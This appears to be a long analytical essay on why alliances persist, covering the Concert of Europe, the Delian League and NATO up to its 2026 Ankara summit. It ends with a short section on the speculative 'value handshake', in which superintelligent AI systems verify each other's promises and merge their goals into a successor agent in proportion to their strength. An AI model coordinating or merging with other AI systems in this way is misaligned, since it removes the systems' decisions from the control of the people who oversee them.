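Regular congresses ended with Verona, but the powers went on holding conferences when a crisis required one. After the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, the powers met in London and made Belgium an independent, neutral state. French troops entered twice to drive out the Dutch and withdrew both times. In 1840 France backed the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman sultan, and the other four powers united against it. France mobilised nearly half a million men before King Louis-Philippe backed down, but by the following summer France was again taking part in joint agreements.

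The political scientist Kalevi Holsti, cited by Slantchev, counted 20 wars between the great powers from 1715 to 1814 and only one in the Concert period, the Crimean War of 1853–1856. At the earlier rate, there would have been seven or eight such wars between 1815 and 1853. Smaller wars continued, including one between Russia and the Ottoman Empire in 1828–1829.

### Fear, exhaustion or changed norms?

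Fear of France partly explains this record. It led the four powers to renew their pact in 1815 and 1818, and they could still unite quickly in 1840. For years most of Prussia's army was stationed on the Rhine and much of Austria's in northern Italy, facing France. But this fear does not explain why Russia, by far the strongest power on the continent, left Austria and Prussia alone.

A common fear of revolution might explain why the victors kept cooperating after Napoleon's defeat. Müller points out in *The Concert of Europe* that the powers remembered how France's revolution had set off the wars, and that unrest in a small state could draw large ones into a clash over influence there. Russia's conduct in 1849 fits this well, since it sent an army to help Austria crush a revolt in Hungary and then withdrew. But Britain never accepted the Troppau doctrine, and in 1830 the powers tolerated revolutions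 in Paris and Belgium.

Exhaustion is the weakest of these explanations. The victors should have been most exhausted just after the fighting, but that is when they prepared to fight each other over Saxony. Slantchev adds that the great wars that ended in 1648, 1763 and 1918 did not make governments give up war as a tool.

The historian Paul Schroeder argued that Britain and Russia were so much stronger than the other powers after 1815 that no balance of power existed, and that peace lasted because statesmen had absorbed new norms of restraint and respect for each other's rights. The diplomacy over Greece and Belgium supports his claim about norms, because the powers repeatedly promised in writing to seek no territory or exclusive influence for themselves. Jennifer Mitzen's *Power in Concert* suggests that such promises could have worked because governments that make commitments in a shared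 forum come under pressure to keep them, even if no one can enforce them.

The congress itself is hard to reconcile with Schroeder's account. Alexander defended his hold on Poland by daring the other powers to drive out his 200,000 men, and he kept it. Schroeder treated the episode as a last instance of eighteenth-century politics. Slantchev replies that Schroeder sets aside evidence that contradicts his theory, and does not explain why preferences changed in 1815 or why they changed back in the 1850s.

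### Jervis and the war against a would-be hegemon

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that concerts arise only after a major war against a state that might have dominated all the others. Such a war makes governments more aware of how much harm war does, creates close bonds among the victors and leaves the loser too distrusted to be anyone's ally. These effects wear off, so a concert is temporary. Jervis counted three concerts: one after 1815, which was strongest until 1822, and one after each world war, both of which lasted only about a year.

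Jervis's theory fits the timing of the first years, because cooperation was closest when memories of the war were fresh. Its claim about allies fits badly, since Britain and Austria allied with France before the congress was over. The theory also can't by itself explain why one concert lasted almost forty years and two others about one year each. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, objects that Jervis built his definition from the nineteenth-century case, which makes that case a poor test of it.

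### A settlement worth defending

Slantchev's own explanation does not depend on a change in the powers' attitudes. He argues that the peace held because the powers had divided the land roughly in line with their strength, which left the strongest little reason to attack, and had ensured that the rest would lose more than they gained by attacking. Russia had Poland, and Britain had naval bases overseas and friendly states along the North Sea coast. France, which had more reason to want a change, faced an enlarged Netherlands, Prussia on the Rhine, neutral Switzerland and a strengthened Sardinia, with Austria behind it in Italy. Any French advance would directly hurt at least one great power, so no treaty had to oblige all of them to respond. Britain stated plainly in an 1818 memorandum that the treaties did not.

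Slantchev supports the argument by comparing Vienna with the peace of Utrecht in 1713. Then, too, a coalition had beaten a France that was trying to dominate Europe, and it also readmitted France quickly, formed a quadruple alliance and held conferences. Wars soon followed anyway, so those arrangements cannot by themselves explain the calm after 1815. One difference was that Napoleon had eliminated most of the small German states that tempted their neighbours, and the victors restored only 38 of more than 350.

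He also looks for moments when a dissatisfied power tested the settlement. Prussia stayed out of Belgium in 1830 after France threatened to resist, and France yielded in 1840. In 1850, Prussia dropped its plan to lead a German union when Austria mobilised.

Russia's behaviour over the Greek revolt of 1821 is harder to explain. No coalition could have stopped a Russian attack on the Ottoman Empire, yet Alexander waited for the other powers' approval, which never came. Slantchev thinks he valued the European settlement too much to risk it, while Schroeder would call his waiting restraint. After Alexander died in 1825, his successor, Nicholas I, took a harder line and went to war in 1828. Neither the map of Europe nor its norms had changed much by then, so some of the earlier caution probably came from Alexander himself.

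The settlement depended heavily on Russia, which needed it less than the others did. The Vienna treaties did not cover the Ottoman lands, and Britain and France fought Russia over them in the Crimean War. The peace of 1856 neutralised the Black Sea, which Russia found humiliating. Russia then stopped defending the European order and began working with France to change it.

Two crises over Schleswig show the difference this made. In 1848 Prussia supported a revolt there against Denmark, and Russia, backed by Britain and France, used warnings to push Prussia into an armistice. In 1864 no Russian warning held Prussia back, and it seized the duchy together with Austria. This is Slantchev's best evidence, since little else about the dispute had changed. However, Prussia had Austria as an ally in 1864, so Russia's absence may not have been the only reason it went ahead.

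## The Delian League and the Athenian empire

The Greek cities that joined Athens against Persia in the winter of 478/477 BC formed an alliance that modern historians call the Delian League. It outlasted the war with Persia, but by then Athens ruled most of its members. They had gradually lost the ability to resist a partner that demanded too much, as Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each could after 1815.

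### The founding

A Greek army under Spartan command defeated the Persian invaders at Plataea in 479 BC. The Spartan general Pausanias then made himself so hated that the allies in the Aegean asked Athens to lead them instead. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, wrote that the Spartans were content with this because they wanted to be rid of the war and trusted Athens. Low, in *The Athenian Empire*, notes that Herodotus, the other main historian of the period, implies that Athens manoeuvred Sparta out of the leadership.

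The League's declared aim was to take revenge on the Persian king by ravaging his land. The historian Moses Finley, in an essay that Low reprints, adds a more practical reason. Persia had invaded Greece twice and might return, and a fleet that controlled the Aegean was the obvious protection.

Athens decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay money. Athenian treasurers collected the payments and kept them on the island of Delos, where the allies held their congresses in the temple. According to Thucydides, the allies began as independent states that acted on the congress's decisions, and their payments initially totaled 460 talents. A talent was 6,000 drachmas, enough to pay 3,000 heavy infantry for a day half a century later. Finley distrusts the figure of 460 talents because the allies wanted a fleet rather than a sum of money, and because nobody has convincingly explained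 how the total could include the ships.

Almost all the surviving evidence comes from Athenians, including Thucydides, who left out much of what happened between the Persian Wars and his main subject, the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. Inscriptions fill some gaps but are hard to date. Some historians have assigned harsh decrees to the 420s, when the politician Cleon was influential, because the decrees sound like him. Finley objects that this reasoning assumes the change in policy that the dates are supposed to prove.

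### Money instead of ships

Allies often fell behind with their money or ships, and Athens was strict about collecting them. Most allies disliked serving far from home, so they arranged to pay instead. Athens spent the payments on its own navy. Thucydides wrote that allies who later revolted had neither the resources nor the experience to fight.

Plutarch's *Life of Cimon*, written some five centuries after the events, describes the same change as a deliberate policy. With the Persians gone, the allies wanted to farm and trade. Other Athenian generals prosecuted allies who failed to serve, but Cimon accepted money and empty ships from those who didn't want to. He trained Athenians aboard the ships in relays, paid with the allies' money, until they became "lords of their own paymasters".

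Paying Athens for ships could be a sensible choice for each ally and still help make Athens dangerous to them all. Suppose Athens has 100 warships and ten allies have 10 each. If one ally pays for ten Athenian ships instead of keeping its own, Athens has 110 and the other allies have 90. That hardly changes the balance, and the ally's citizens can stay at home. If all ten do the same, Athens has 200 ships and the allies have none. An ally that changes its mind must then rebuild its fleet within reach of the Athenian fleet it helped pay for.

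The contest models predict that allies who leave the fighting to a partner will win less often. The Aegean allies who left the fighting to Athens won, but they lost their means of defence. The ships and the common treasury were general assets in Wallander's sense, and Athens put them to new uses, including subduing its own allies.

Both ancient writers blamed the allies for preferring comfort to military service. Finley finds this unfair, since the same cities had earlier been willing to build fleets and fight abroad. He argues that they became reluctant because they were now serving under Athenian command and on Athenian terms. Refusing to serve could bring a siege, so paying instead was safer.

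### Coercion before and after the Eurymedon

The Athenians started using force early. They captured the island of Skyros, enslaved its people and settled their own citizens there, and they made the city of Carystus join the league. When Naxos later tried to leave, Athens besieged it and forced it back in, probably around 470 BC. Thucydides called this the first subjugation of an ally in breach of the original agreement.

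Under Cimon, the league then destroyed a Persian fleet at the mouth of the river Eurymedon in southern Asia Minor, no later than 466 BC. Thucydides put the Persian losses at 200 ships. Plutarch quotes two earlier writers, of whom one put the whole fleet at 350 ships and the other at 600. The defeat left Persia temporarily without a navy that could threaten the Aegean, yet the league continued to grow.

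The loss of a common enemy helps to explain why allies found Athenian coercion harder to accept, but not how it began, since Athens had already coerced Carystus and Naxos before this victory.

The island of Thasos revolted in about 465 BC after a dispute with Athens over markets and a mine on the Thracian coast. The Athenian commander Cimon captured 33 of its ships, according to Plutarch. The Thasians asked Sparta to invade Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt of Sparta's serfs kept the Spartans at home. After more than two years under siege, Thasos surrendered its fleet, walls, mainland ports and mines, and agreed to pay Athens an indemnity and a regular tribute.

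### The treasury and the peace with Persia

Historians usually say that Athens moved the league's treasury from Delos to its own city in 454 BC. Thucydides does not mention the move. The date is based mainly on inscriptions that begin in that year and record the share of the tribute Athens gave to Athena. Finley thinks the money may have moved earlier. Persia had just destroyed an Athenian force in Egypt, so fear of a Persian return may have been a real motive for the move as well as a convenient excuse.

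Athens is said to have made peace with Persia in about 449 BC, in the Peace of Callias. Thucydides does not mention it, and historians still disagree about whether there was a formal treaty. Either way, the large campaigns against Persia ended around then, but Athens kept collecting tribute. Russell Meiggs, in *The Growth of Athenian Imperialism*, accepts that the peace was made and concludes that the league had become an empire by 446/445 BC, when a treaty with Sparta recognised Athens's claim to its allies.

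Finley sees no point in looking for a year when the alliance became an empire. He regards the move of the treasury as a symbol of control that Athens already had. Over time Athens made its allies bring some criminal cases to Athenian courts, and for a period it stopped them from minting their own coins. Aristotle wrote that 700 officials ran the empire, a figure Finley considers credible.

### Samos, Mytilene and equal fear

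Samos, one of the few allies that still had a large navy, revolted in 440 BC with help from a Persian governor. It was turning for protection to the enemy the league had formed to fight. After a siege of about nine months, Samos gave up its ships and walls, which left Chios and the cities of Lesbos as the only allies with their own fleets.

Mytilene, the chief city of Lesbos, revolted in 428 BC, when plague and war with Sparta had weakened Athens. Thucydides has its envoys tell the Spartans that a secure alliance requires "each party to be equally afraid of the other". When the fear is equal, a state that wants to take advantage of its partner holds back because it cannot expect to win.

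The envoys said that they had joined Athens to free the Greeks from Persia. They became afraid when Athens eased its war on Persia and began to subdue its allies. The allies could not unite to defend themselves, because so many of them had a vote.

Mytilene's envoys explained why Athens had left their city independent for so long. They said Athens had led the stronger allies against the weaker ones first, so that the strong would have no one to help them when their turn came. Having the stronger allies along also made each campaign look just, since states with votes of their own would hardly join an unjust attack. Athens feared that Mytilene's navy might join Sparta, and the envoys admitted that their city had also protected itself by courting Athenian politicians. The Mytileneans did not expect this protection to last, so they revolted while Athens was weak. Bulgaria's leaders reasoned in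 a similar way in 1913.

The envoys needed Sparta's help and had good reason to present themselves as victims. But Mytilene had sent ships on Athenian campaigns, and Athens's informants accused it of forcing the rest of Lesbos under its rule. Low also warns that Thucydides based his speeches partly on what he thought the situation required each speaker to say. The speech is therefore better evidence of how a well-informed Greek understood unequal alliances than of what the envoys said. Its account of equal fear does fit what happened, because Mytilene kept its independence as long as Athens had reason to worry about its fleet.

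When Mytilene surrendered in 427 BC, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all its men and enslave the women and children. It reversed the decision the next day, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the killing. Cleon, who wanted the massacre, and Diodotus, who opposed it, both pointed out that a ruined city pays no revenue. Athens did better by keeping its allies alive and taxing them, a consideration missing from Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which expelled members lose everything.

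The Athenians still executed more than 1,000 of those they held responsible, pulled down the city's walls and took its ships. They divided most of Lesbos into 3,000 plots, reserved 300 for the gods and gave the rest to Athenian citizens. The Lesbians farmed the land and paid two minae a year in rent for each plot. The rent on the citizens' 2,700 plots came to 90 talents a year, almost a fifth of the league's original assessment.

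### Did the members want to stay?

Small cities on the coast gained from the league because its fleet kept Persian warships out of the Aegean. A city that paid for protection also did not have to man its own ships. That may have been a fair exchange while Athens provided the protection, and Finley accepts that the league was welcome when it began.

De Ste. Croix (1954), in *The Character of the Athenian Empire*, argued that most people in the allied cities wanted to remain under Athens even in the empire's last thirty years, and that only the rich wanted to leave. He found that Thucydides' detailed narrative contradicted Thucydides' frequent statements that the subjects hated Athens.

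At Mytilene, a Spartan commander gave heavy weapons to the common people so that they could attack the besiegers. The people mutinied instead, and the city's rulers had to surrender. At Chios in 412 BC, the few who planned a revolt did not dare tell the people until a Spartan force arrived. The people of Samos stayed loyal until Athens lost the war, and Athens gave them citizenship. On Thasos, the common people seem to have favoured Athens despite their memory of the siege. De Ste. Croix acknowledged that Scione, in the north, was probably an exception.

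This evidence fits more than one explanation. The people of Mytilene were also short of food, and when they mutinied they demanded that the authorities share out the remaining food. Other cities may have stayed loyal because they expected Athens to win or feared what it would do to rebels, a possibility that de Ste. Croix recognised.

The poor in an allied city might also prefer distant Athenian rule to rule by their own rich citizens, whom Sparta might help take power if the city left the empire. *Athens and Its Allies* (2023) quotes de Ste. Croix himself as seeing no reason for the lower classes to stay in the empire if their city could be fairly sure of its independence outside it. Such support did not require loyalty to the alliance's original purpose and could outlast the Persian threat.

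### The promises of 378/377 BC

Sparta, with Persian money supporting its fleet, defeated Athens in 404 BC and ended the Athenian empire. Sparta's dominance then alarmed other Greeks, and in 378/377 BC Athens invited them into a new alliance, the Second Athenian League. The founding decree, translated in full in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC*, states that the league's aim was to make the Spartans leave the Greeks free. About sixty states joined.

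Athens had to persuade the allies that it would not build another empire, so it publicly renounced many of its old practices. It also gave the allies a way to enforce some of its promises.

| Practice under the earlier league | Promise in 378/377 BC | After Sparta's defeat in 371 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute | None | Athens collected "contributions" |
| Athenian settlers on allied land | No Athenian, and not the city itself, may own land or houses there | Athens settled citizens on Samos, which was not a member |
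| Garrisons and governors | None | Athens kept a garrison on Andros during the war of the 350s |
| Interference with local government | Each ally keeps the constitution it wants | No clear evidence that Athens imposed one |

If an Athenian bought land in an allied state, any ally could report the purchase to the allies' representatives, who would sell the land, give half the proceeds to the informer and keep the other half for the allies in common. An Athenian who proposed repealing the decree's terms would lose his civic rights and property, and a court of Athenians and allies could sentence him to death or exile.

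These were serious commitments, but they had gaps. The penalties applied to individual Athenians and did not cover the assembly as a whole ignoring the decree. Athens could not collect tribute but could still ask for money under another name, although allies who wanted a fleet had to pay for it somehow. The ban on settlers covered only members' territory.

Thebes, a member of the Second Athenian League, broke Sparta's power at the battle of Leuctra in 371 BC. Two years later Athens allied with Sparta against Thebes but kept the league together. On paper, Athens kept its promises and treated its allies better than it had in the previous century. But the Athenian settlement on Samos in 365 BC must have reminded other islanders of that earlier treatment. Hamilton (1980), in *Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism*, writes that the league soon led to a revival of Athenian imperialism.

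In 357 BC Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium broke away with the support of Mausolus, the ruler of Caria on the coast of Asia Minor. The decree of 378/377 had offered new members the same terms as Chios. Unlike most members of the earlier league, the four rebels still had warships, and they revolted together. They defeated the Athenian fleet at Chios, and in 355 BC Athens accepted their independence.

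## NATO after the Soviet collapse

NATO allows a stricter test of alliance theories than the Athenian leagues, whose outcome historians already know. Some scholars published forecasts of NATO's future while the Soviet Union was collapsing or just afterward, so they could not adjust their theories to fit the result.

### The forecasts of 1990 and 1993

In *Back to the Future* (1990), the political scientist John Mearsheimer made one of the best-known forecasts of NATO's future. In his scenario, the Soviet Union would withdraw its forces from Eastern Europe, and people in the United States, Britain and Germany would then ask why American and British troops were still in Germany. Once those troops left, NATO and the Warsaw Pact would either dissolve or "persist on paper" without functioning as alliances.

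He gave no date for this and did not call it inevitable. He thought the Soviet Union was also quite likely to keep significant forces in Eastern Europe, in which case NATO would shrink but continue. If the superpowers did leave, he expected the next few decades in Europe to be more violent than the Cold War, though probably less so than the years from 1900 to 1945. Germany, France, Britain and perhaps Italy would become major powers alongside a weakened Soviet Union, and rivalry among them would be harder to keep stable than rivalry between two powers.

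He published a shorter version, *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War*, in *The Atlantic* that August. According to its heading, which left out the conditions, Europe was preparing to return to the system that had produced its wars between 1648 and 1945.

In a footnote, Mearsheimer also predicted that a united Germany would probably reject NATO in its existing form. He thought some Western leaders wanted to keep the alliance partly to reassure Germany and partly to protect its neighbours from it, and he argued that Germany would not long accept an arrangement that assumed it could not be trusted.

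Kenneth Waltz's forecast about NATO followed from his theory of the balance of power. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he argued that Russia's decline had left the United States unchecked and that other powers would eventually balance against it. He named Japan, China and either Germany or a West European state as possible new great powers. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he recalled that in the 1993 article he had expected NATO "to dwindle at the Cold War's end and ultimately to disappear". He set no date for NATO's disappearance, so that part of the forecast cannot be proved wrong.

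### Scoring them

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December. According to figures Wallander collected, the United States cut its forces in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000 during the 1990s, and NATO's European members cut theirs by more than 500,000. But the alliance grew from 16 countries in 1990 to 32 in 2024.

NATO also began to fight, bombing Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and Yugoslavia during the Kosovo war of 1999. The allies have invoked Article 5 of their treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They took command of the international force in Afghanistan in 2003 and stayed until 2021, when the Taliban retook the country. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after both had stayed out throughout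 the Cold War.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Mearsheimer, 1990: if Soviet, American and British troops all leave central Europe, both alliances stop functioning | The Warsaw Pact ended. Soviet troops left, but many American troops stayed, and so did NATO |
| Mearsheimer, 1990: a united Germany will probably reject NATO as it then was | Germany stayed |
| Mearsheimer, 1990: if the superpowers leave, Europe becomes more prone to war | Large wars followed in Yugoslavia and Ukraine, but none between NATO members |
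| Waltz, 1993: NATO dwindles and finally disappears | Its forces dwindled for two decades while its membership grew |
| Waltz, 1993: other powers balance against the United States | China became a great power. America's allies in Europe did not form a bloc against it |

Mearsheimer can fairly answer that his main scenario has not been tested, because the Americans did not leave. However, he expected the Soviet withdrawal to lead to an American one, and he was wrong. That prediction is the part of his argument that matters most for whether alliances outlive their enemies.

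His predictions about violence were more accurate than those about alliances. He counted no more than about 15,000 deaths in the two European conflicts between 1945 and 1990, while the Bosnian war alone killed around 100,000 people. But he had expected the danger to come from rivalry among the major powers. Yugoslavia broke up for internal reasons, and Britain, France and Germany argued over how to respond without preparing to fight each other.

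Optimists were right that NATO would last, but their forecast of a quiet Europe also failed. The political scientist Sten Rynning describes a liberal argument, influential among policymakers as well as scholars, that victory in the Cold War had ended the contest for territory in Europe. On this view, Russia would modernise in time and NATO could turn to global dangers. The Russian invasions of Ukraine contradict the claim that the contest for territory was over.

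### Old procedures in Bosnia

McCalla attributed NATO's persistence to its place in a much wider set of relationships among its members, covering many issues at once.

Wallander examined which parts of NATO its members kept and found that they gave up much of what they had built to counter a Soviet attack. In 1990, 70–90% of NATO's units could be ready within two days. By 1999, only 35–60% of a smaller force could be ready within thirty days. The allies also removed 80% of their shorter-range nuclear weapons from Europe and cut the number of command headquarters from 65 to 20.

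NATO's members kept their procedures for making decisions and the integrated command that carried them out. Under the "silence procedure", the secretary general's office circulates a proposal and treats it as approved unless a member objects. Governments had become reluctant to be the one that objected, so most of these proposals passed. In the integrated command, officers from different countries had planned and trained together for forty years.

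Bosnia showed the value of NATO's military command structure. In 1993 and 1994 NATO aircraft operated there under a "dual-key" arrangement, which required both the United Nations and NATO to approve an attack. It worked so badly that the allies insisted on a single chain of command in later operations. When they sent a peacekeeping force at the end of 1995, they built its command around the headquarters of an existing rapid-reaction corps. The United Nations and the OSCE had no comparable military staff.

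NATO also extended its procedures to former enemies. Under the Partnership for Peace, a programme of joint exercises that began in 1994, soldiers from former Warsaw Pact countries trained with NATO forces. The exercises required compatible equipment, such as fuel hoses that fit another army's tanks, so NATO had to give these countries technical standards that it had spent forty years hiding from them.

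This is good evidence that the institutions helped, but it starts too late to fully explain NATO's survival. Officials told Wallander that until about 1993 the alliance had survived through inertia and a general feeling that it must not disappear. In 1992, with war spreading in Bosnia, NATO had neither planned nor trained for anything except defending its own territory, and its members were reluctant to try. Something else must have sustained the alliance until it took on new missions. Wallander also interviewed only fifteen American officials and one analyst, all of whom had worked on NATO, and no European officials. Her interviewees knew the decisions well, but they may give the organisation more credit than outsiders would.

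Afghanistan was a harder test for NATO than Bosnia or Kosovo. *NATO's Dilemma*, an article in a student journal, attributes success in those two operations largely to new assets the allies developed for them, and argues that the allies needed to do the same for Afghanistan. NATO's general procedures allowed dozens of countries to operate there together but did not produce a government that could survive without foreign troops. If members valued NATO mainly for such missions, the defeat in 2021 should have made some of them question their membership. None left, which suggests that by then they had another reason to stay.

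The doctoral dissertation *When NATO adapts* finds that NATO adapts to crises better than other international institutions do, but only during limited periods. It also finds that the changes are often smaller than the crisis seemed to require.

### Waltz's reply

In 2000 Waltz gave two answers to his critics. The first was that he had been right "in a basic sense", because NATO had guaranteed its members against the Soviet Union and nobody could now say whom it guaranteed them against. He pointed out that in July 1990 the alliance promised new military plans, and that by the end of the month its main European members had announced large cuts without waiting for those plans.

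This is partly fair, but he had forecast that NATO would disappear, and redefining "alliance" to exclude it is a poor defense of that forecast.

His second answer was that NATO's fate depended on what its strongest member wanted, and the United States wanted to keep its hold over European foreign and military policy. In older alliances, the main members were of similar size and needed each other's armies. In NATO, the United States supplied most of the protection, and when France left the integrated command in 1966, American officials did not think they had to spend more on defence to make up for it.

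Waltz had evidence for this. In 1991, when France and Germany were considering a separate European defence organisation, the American official Reginald Bartholomew wrote to warn European governments against taking independent positions. Domestic politics also encouraged NATO's enlargement. President Bill Clinton promoted it in speeches in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, where many voters had family ties to Eastern Europe, and American arms companies lobbied for it because new members would need new weapons.

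Waltz admitted that realists had been wrong to expect NATO's end, but he blamed "an underestimation of America's folly" rather than the theory. He argued that a state without rivals can ignore pressures that would constrain a weaker one. That may be true, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any outcome, since realists could have attributed NATO's dissolution to the balance of power and can attribute its survival to American freedom of choice.

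Waltz's account also contains evidence against his argument. The Polish and Czech presidents, Lech Wałęsa and Václav Havel, were clamouring for their countries to join NATO. Small states do not usually ask to come under a stronger power's control, so these two must have expected something in return. Waltz thought their military security was not in jeopardy and their real problems were economic. He also suggested that trouble in the Balkans might delay further enlargement indefinitely, but seven more countries joined in 2004, including the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union.

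His predictions about Russia held up better. He warned that enlargement would strengthen Russians opposed to democracy and push Russia towards China. Russia did become more authoritarian and move closer to China, although scholars still dispute how much NATO had to do with either.

### An alliance of democracies?

Risse-Kappen argued that democracies had formed a community before they feared the Soviet Union, a view that predicted NATO's survival better than Waltz's theory did. Thies added that elections help such an alliance get through its quarrels. They regularly bring in new leaders, so a government that cannot agree with an ally today can wait for that ally's next leader. He also argued that no elected leader wants to be remembered for wrecking NATO.

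Thies noticed that people had repeatedly announced NATO's end, over the Suez crisis of 1956, France's withdrawal from NATO's military command, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. Each time, writers explained why the current crisis was worse than the previous ones, but none of them defined "crisis" in a way that let readers check this. That record is a good reason to distrust any single prediction of collapse, including those made since 2025, though it doesn't prove that NATO can survive every quarrel.

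NATO's membership has never closely matched the theory that common democratic values hold it together. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found the alliance. Turkey and Hungary have both become less democratic since Thies wrote, but both remain members, and their partners still plan to defend them despite complaining about them. Common values may make the alliance easier to maintain, but it can clearly survive without every member sharing them.

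### Keeping an eye on Germany and Russia

NATO's members also had reasons to keep it that they seldom stated in public. In *Primed for Peace*, Van Evera described a fear at the end of the Cold War that Germany had behaved well since 1945 only because it was not free to behave badly. He wrote that people often thought this and sometimes whispered it but rarely said it openly.

According to Wallander, officials worried about the "renationalisation" of defence. Without NATO, each European country would have to build its own complete armed forces, and its neighbours would have to guess their purpose. In the September 1990 treaty that allowed it to unite, Germany agreed to limit its forces to 370,000 personnel and repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer had expected Germans to resent such arrangements, but they seem to have decided that reassuring their neighbours was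 worth accepting the limits.

The other remaining fear was that Russia would recover its strength and become a threat again. Wallander found that American officials did not want to accept even a small chance of this. Countries closer to Russia thought the chance was higher, which is the simplest explanation for why so many of them wanted to join NATO.

Fear of Germany is a weaker explanation for NATO's survival today than it was in 1990. In 2026 the allies publicly welcomed a militarily stronger Europe, in which Germany has the largest economy. Neighbours that still feared Germany would have reason to resist its rearmament. However, American troops are still in Germany, so nobody knows whether its neighbours would be equally relaxed if those troops left.

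### The Warsaw Pact

The Warsaw Pact also had shared institutions. From 1955 it had a political committee and a joint command, always under a Soviet officer, and its armies used common equipment and trained together. If shared institutions were enough to preserve an alliance, the Pact should have had a fair chance of surviving too.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 even though NATO, its official enemy, still existed and was relatively stronger than before. This is hard to explain if outside threats hold alliances together, unless the Pact's members never saw NATO as the main threat. Many people in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia saw the Soviet army as the greater danger. It had already invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia to keep them in the alliance.

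The Warsaw Pact dissolved after the Soviet Union stopped enforcing membership. In 1989 Gorbachev let communist governments fall without sending in troops, whereas Athens had sent its fleet when its allies revolted. The new governments wanted Soviet forces out. East Germany left in 1990 to join West Germany, and the remaining members agreed to dissolve the military command in the spring of 1991. By 2004 NATO included the territory of every 1989 Pact member except the Soviet Union.

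The comparison shows that joint staffs cannot hold an alliance together if most members want to leave and nobody forces them to stay. It is weaker evidence on whether institutions saved NATO, because the two alliances also differed in how their members were governed and whether they had joined freely.

### Was the threat ever low enough?

A sceptic could object that NATO's survival is unsurprising because the threat from Moscow never really went away. Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons after 1991, and by 2014 it was taking territory from Ukraine.

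The military record, however, suggests that the allies did not expect an attack for at least part of the period, since they let most of their forces take a month or more to get ready. In the London Declaration of 1990 they stated that they no longer considered the Soviet Union an adversary, and their cuts in troops and nuclear weapons show that they meant it. A little over 22 years passed between the Soviet collapse and the seizure of Crimea, longer than the 13.4 years that the average defensive alliance lasts in Duffield's data.

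NATO therefore survived about two decades with only a weak and uncertain threat, but that does not show it could last indefinitely without one. Its survival after 2014, and the entry of Finland and Sweden, fit Walt's balance-of-threat theory as well as they fit any theory of institutions.

### From The Hague to Ankara

At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies promised to spend 5% of GDP a year on defence and related needs by 2035, the figure President Donald Trump had demanded. The Greek news outlet Parapolitika reported that each ally would submit annual plans showing a credible path to the target. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye looms large as NATO agrees on stronger defense* quotes Trump as calling the pledge "a great victory for everybody". He signed a declaration that reaffirmed Article 5, though on his way to the summit he had told reporters that there were many definitions of it.

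In February 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the allies that the United States could no longer focus primarily on Europe's security. That October, the United States announced that it would bring a brigade home from Eastern Europe without replacing it.

The dispute over Greenland was more unusual. Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, a founding member of NATO. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to acquire it. A year later he threatened tariffs on eight European allies that opposed him, then withdrew the threat. Thies had argued that NATO's democracies do not fear one another, and the dispute was the clearest evidence against that claim since he made it.

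NATO's leaders met again in July 2026, in Ankara. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), they called Russia a long-term threat and reported that the European members and Canada had raised their core defence investment by more than $139 billion in 2025. They also pledged €70 billion in military aid to Ukraine for 2026 and at least as much for 2027. The declaration does not mention Greenland or the number of American troops in Europe.

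Al Arabiya's *NATO allies confirm ‘ironclad commitment’ to collective defense in summit declaration* (2026) lists Trump among the leaders who affirmed Article 5. It also notes that ambassadors had approved the text before the summit. The wording is therefore limited evidence of what any president would do in a war. Secretary General Mark Rutte claimed at his closing press conference that the alliance was "stronger than ever" (NATO, 2026), but his job of holding it together left him little room to say anything else.

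In NATO's *Secretary General on the Ankara Summit* (2026), Rutte described the shift of responsibility to Europe and Canada as "NATO 3.0". This shift tests Waltz's reply that NATO survived because Washington wanted control over European defence. If he is right, NATO should weaken as Washington hands over responsibility for that defence. So far the Europeans have responded by spending more within NATO, but the shift has only begun.

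### The source of the strain

Walt listed changing threats and doubts about a partner's reliability among the main reasons alliances collapse. A weaker threat explains the troop cuts of the 1990s well, but not the quarrels of 2025 and 2026, when European governments were more worried about Russia than at any time since the Cold War.

Those governments doubted whether the United States would fight for them. Part of the reason is strategic. American planners now worry more about China than about Russia, and they may consider a threat manageable even when it seems grave to Poland. A different president might therefore also have moved forces out of Europe.

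Greenland is harder to explain in that way. A 1951 agreement with Denmark already lets the United States keep forces there, so Washington did not need to own the island to defend it. The threat to an ally's territory came from a change in American leadership, and it deepened existing doubts about the American promise to defend allies. The strain on the alliance therefore comes mainly from those doubts, and domestic change in the United States is a large part of the cause.

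What European allies buy would be better evidence of whether they still trust the American promise to defend them than how much they spend. They might be spending more to keep the United States involved, or to prepare to manage without it. If they spend mainly on forces designed to fight under American command, they probably still expect American help, but if they build their own satellites, transport aircraft and command systems to replace American ones, they are preparing for the possibility that it will not come.

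## Value handshakes and merged successor agents

NATO's European members cannot check whether a future American president would honour Article 5. Some writers on AI expect advanced AI systems to be much better at checking each other's promises, so that allies could share out what they had won without fighting over it. In the proposed deal, called a "value handshake", AI systems would divide resources or merge their goals in proportion to their strength.

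### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast carried on 2 April 2018. It is a half-joking April Fools' Day speculation about God, so it was never meant as a forecast.

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an example in which one superintelligence wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would use up resources, might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and could drive the loser to destroy everything. If both know that the paperclip maker would win 60% of the time, they could instead replace themselves with an agreed successor that makes 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks.

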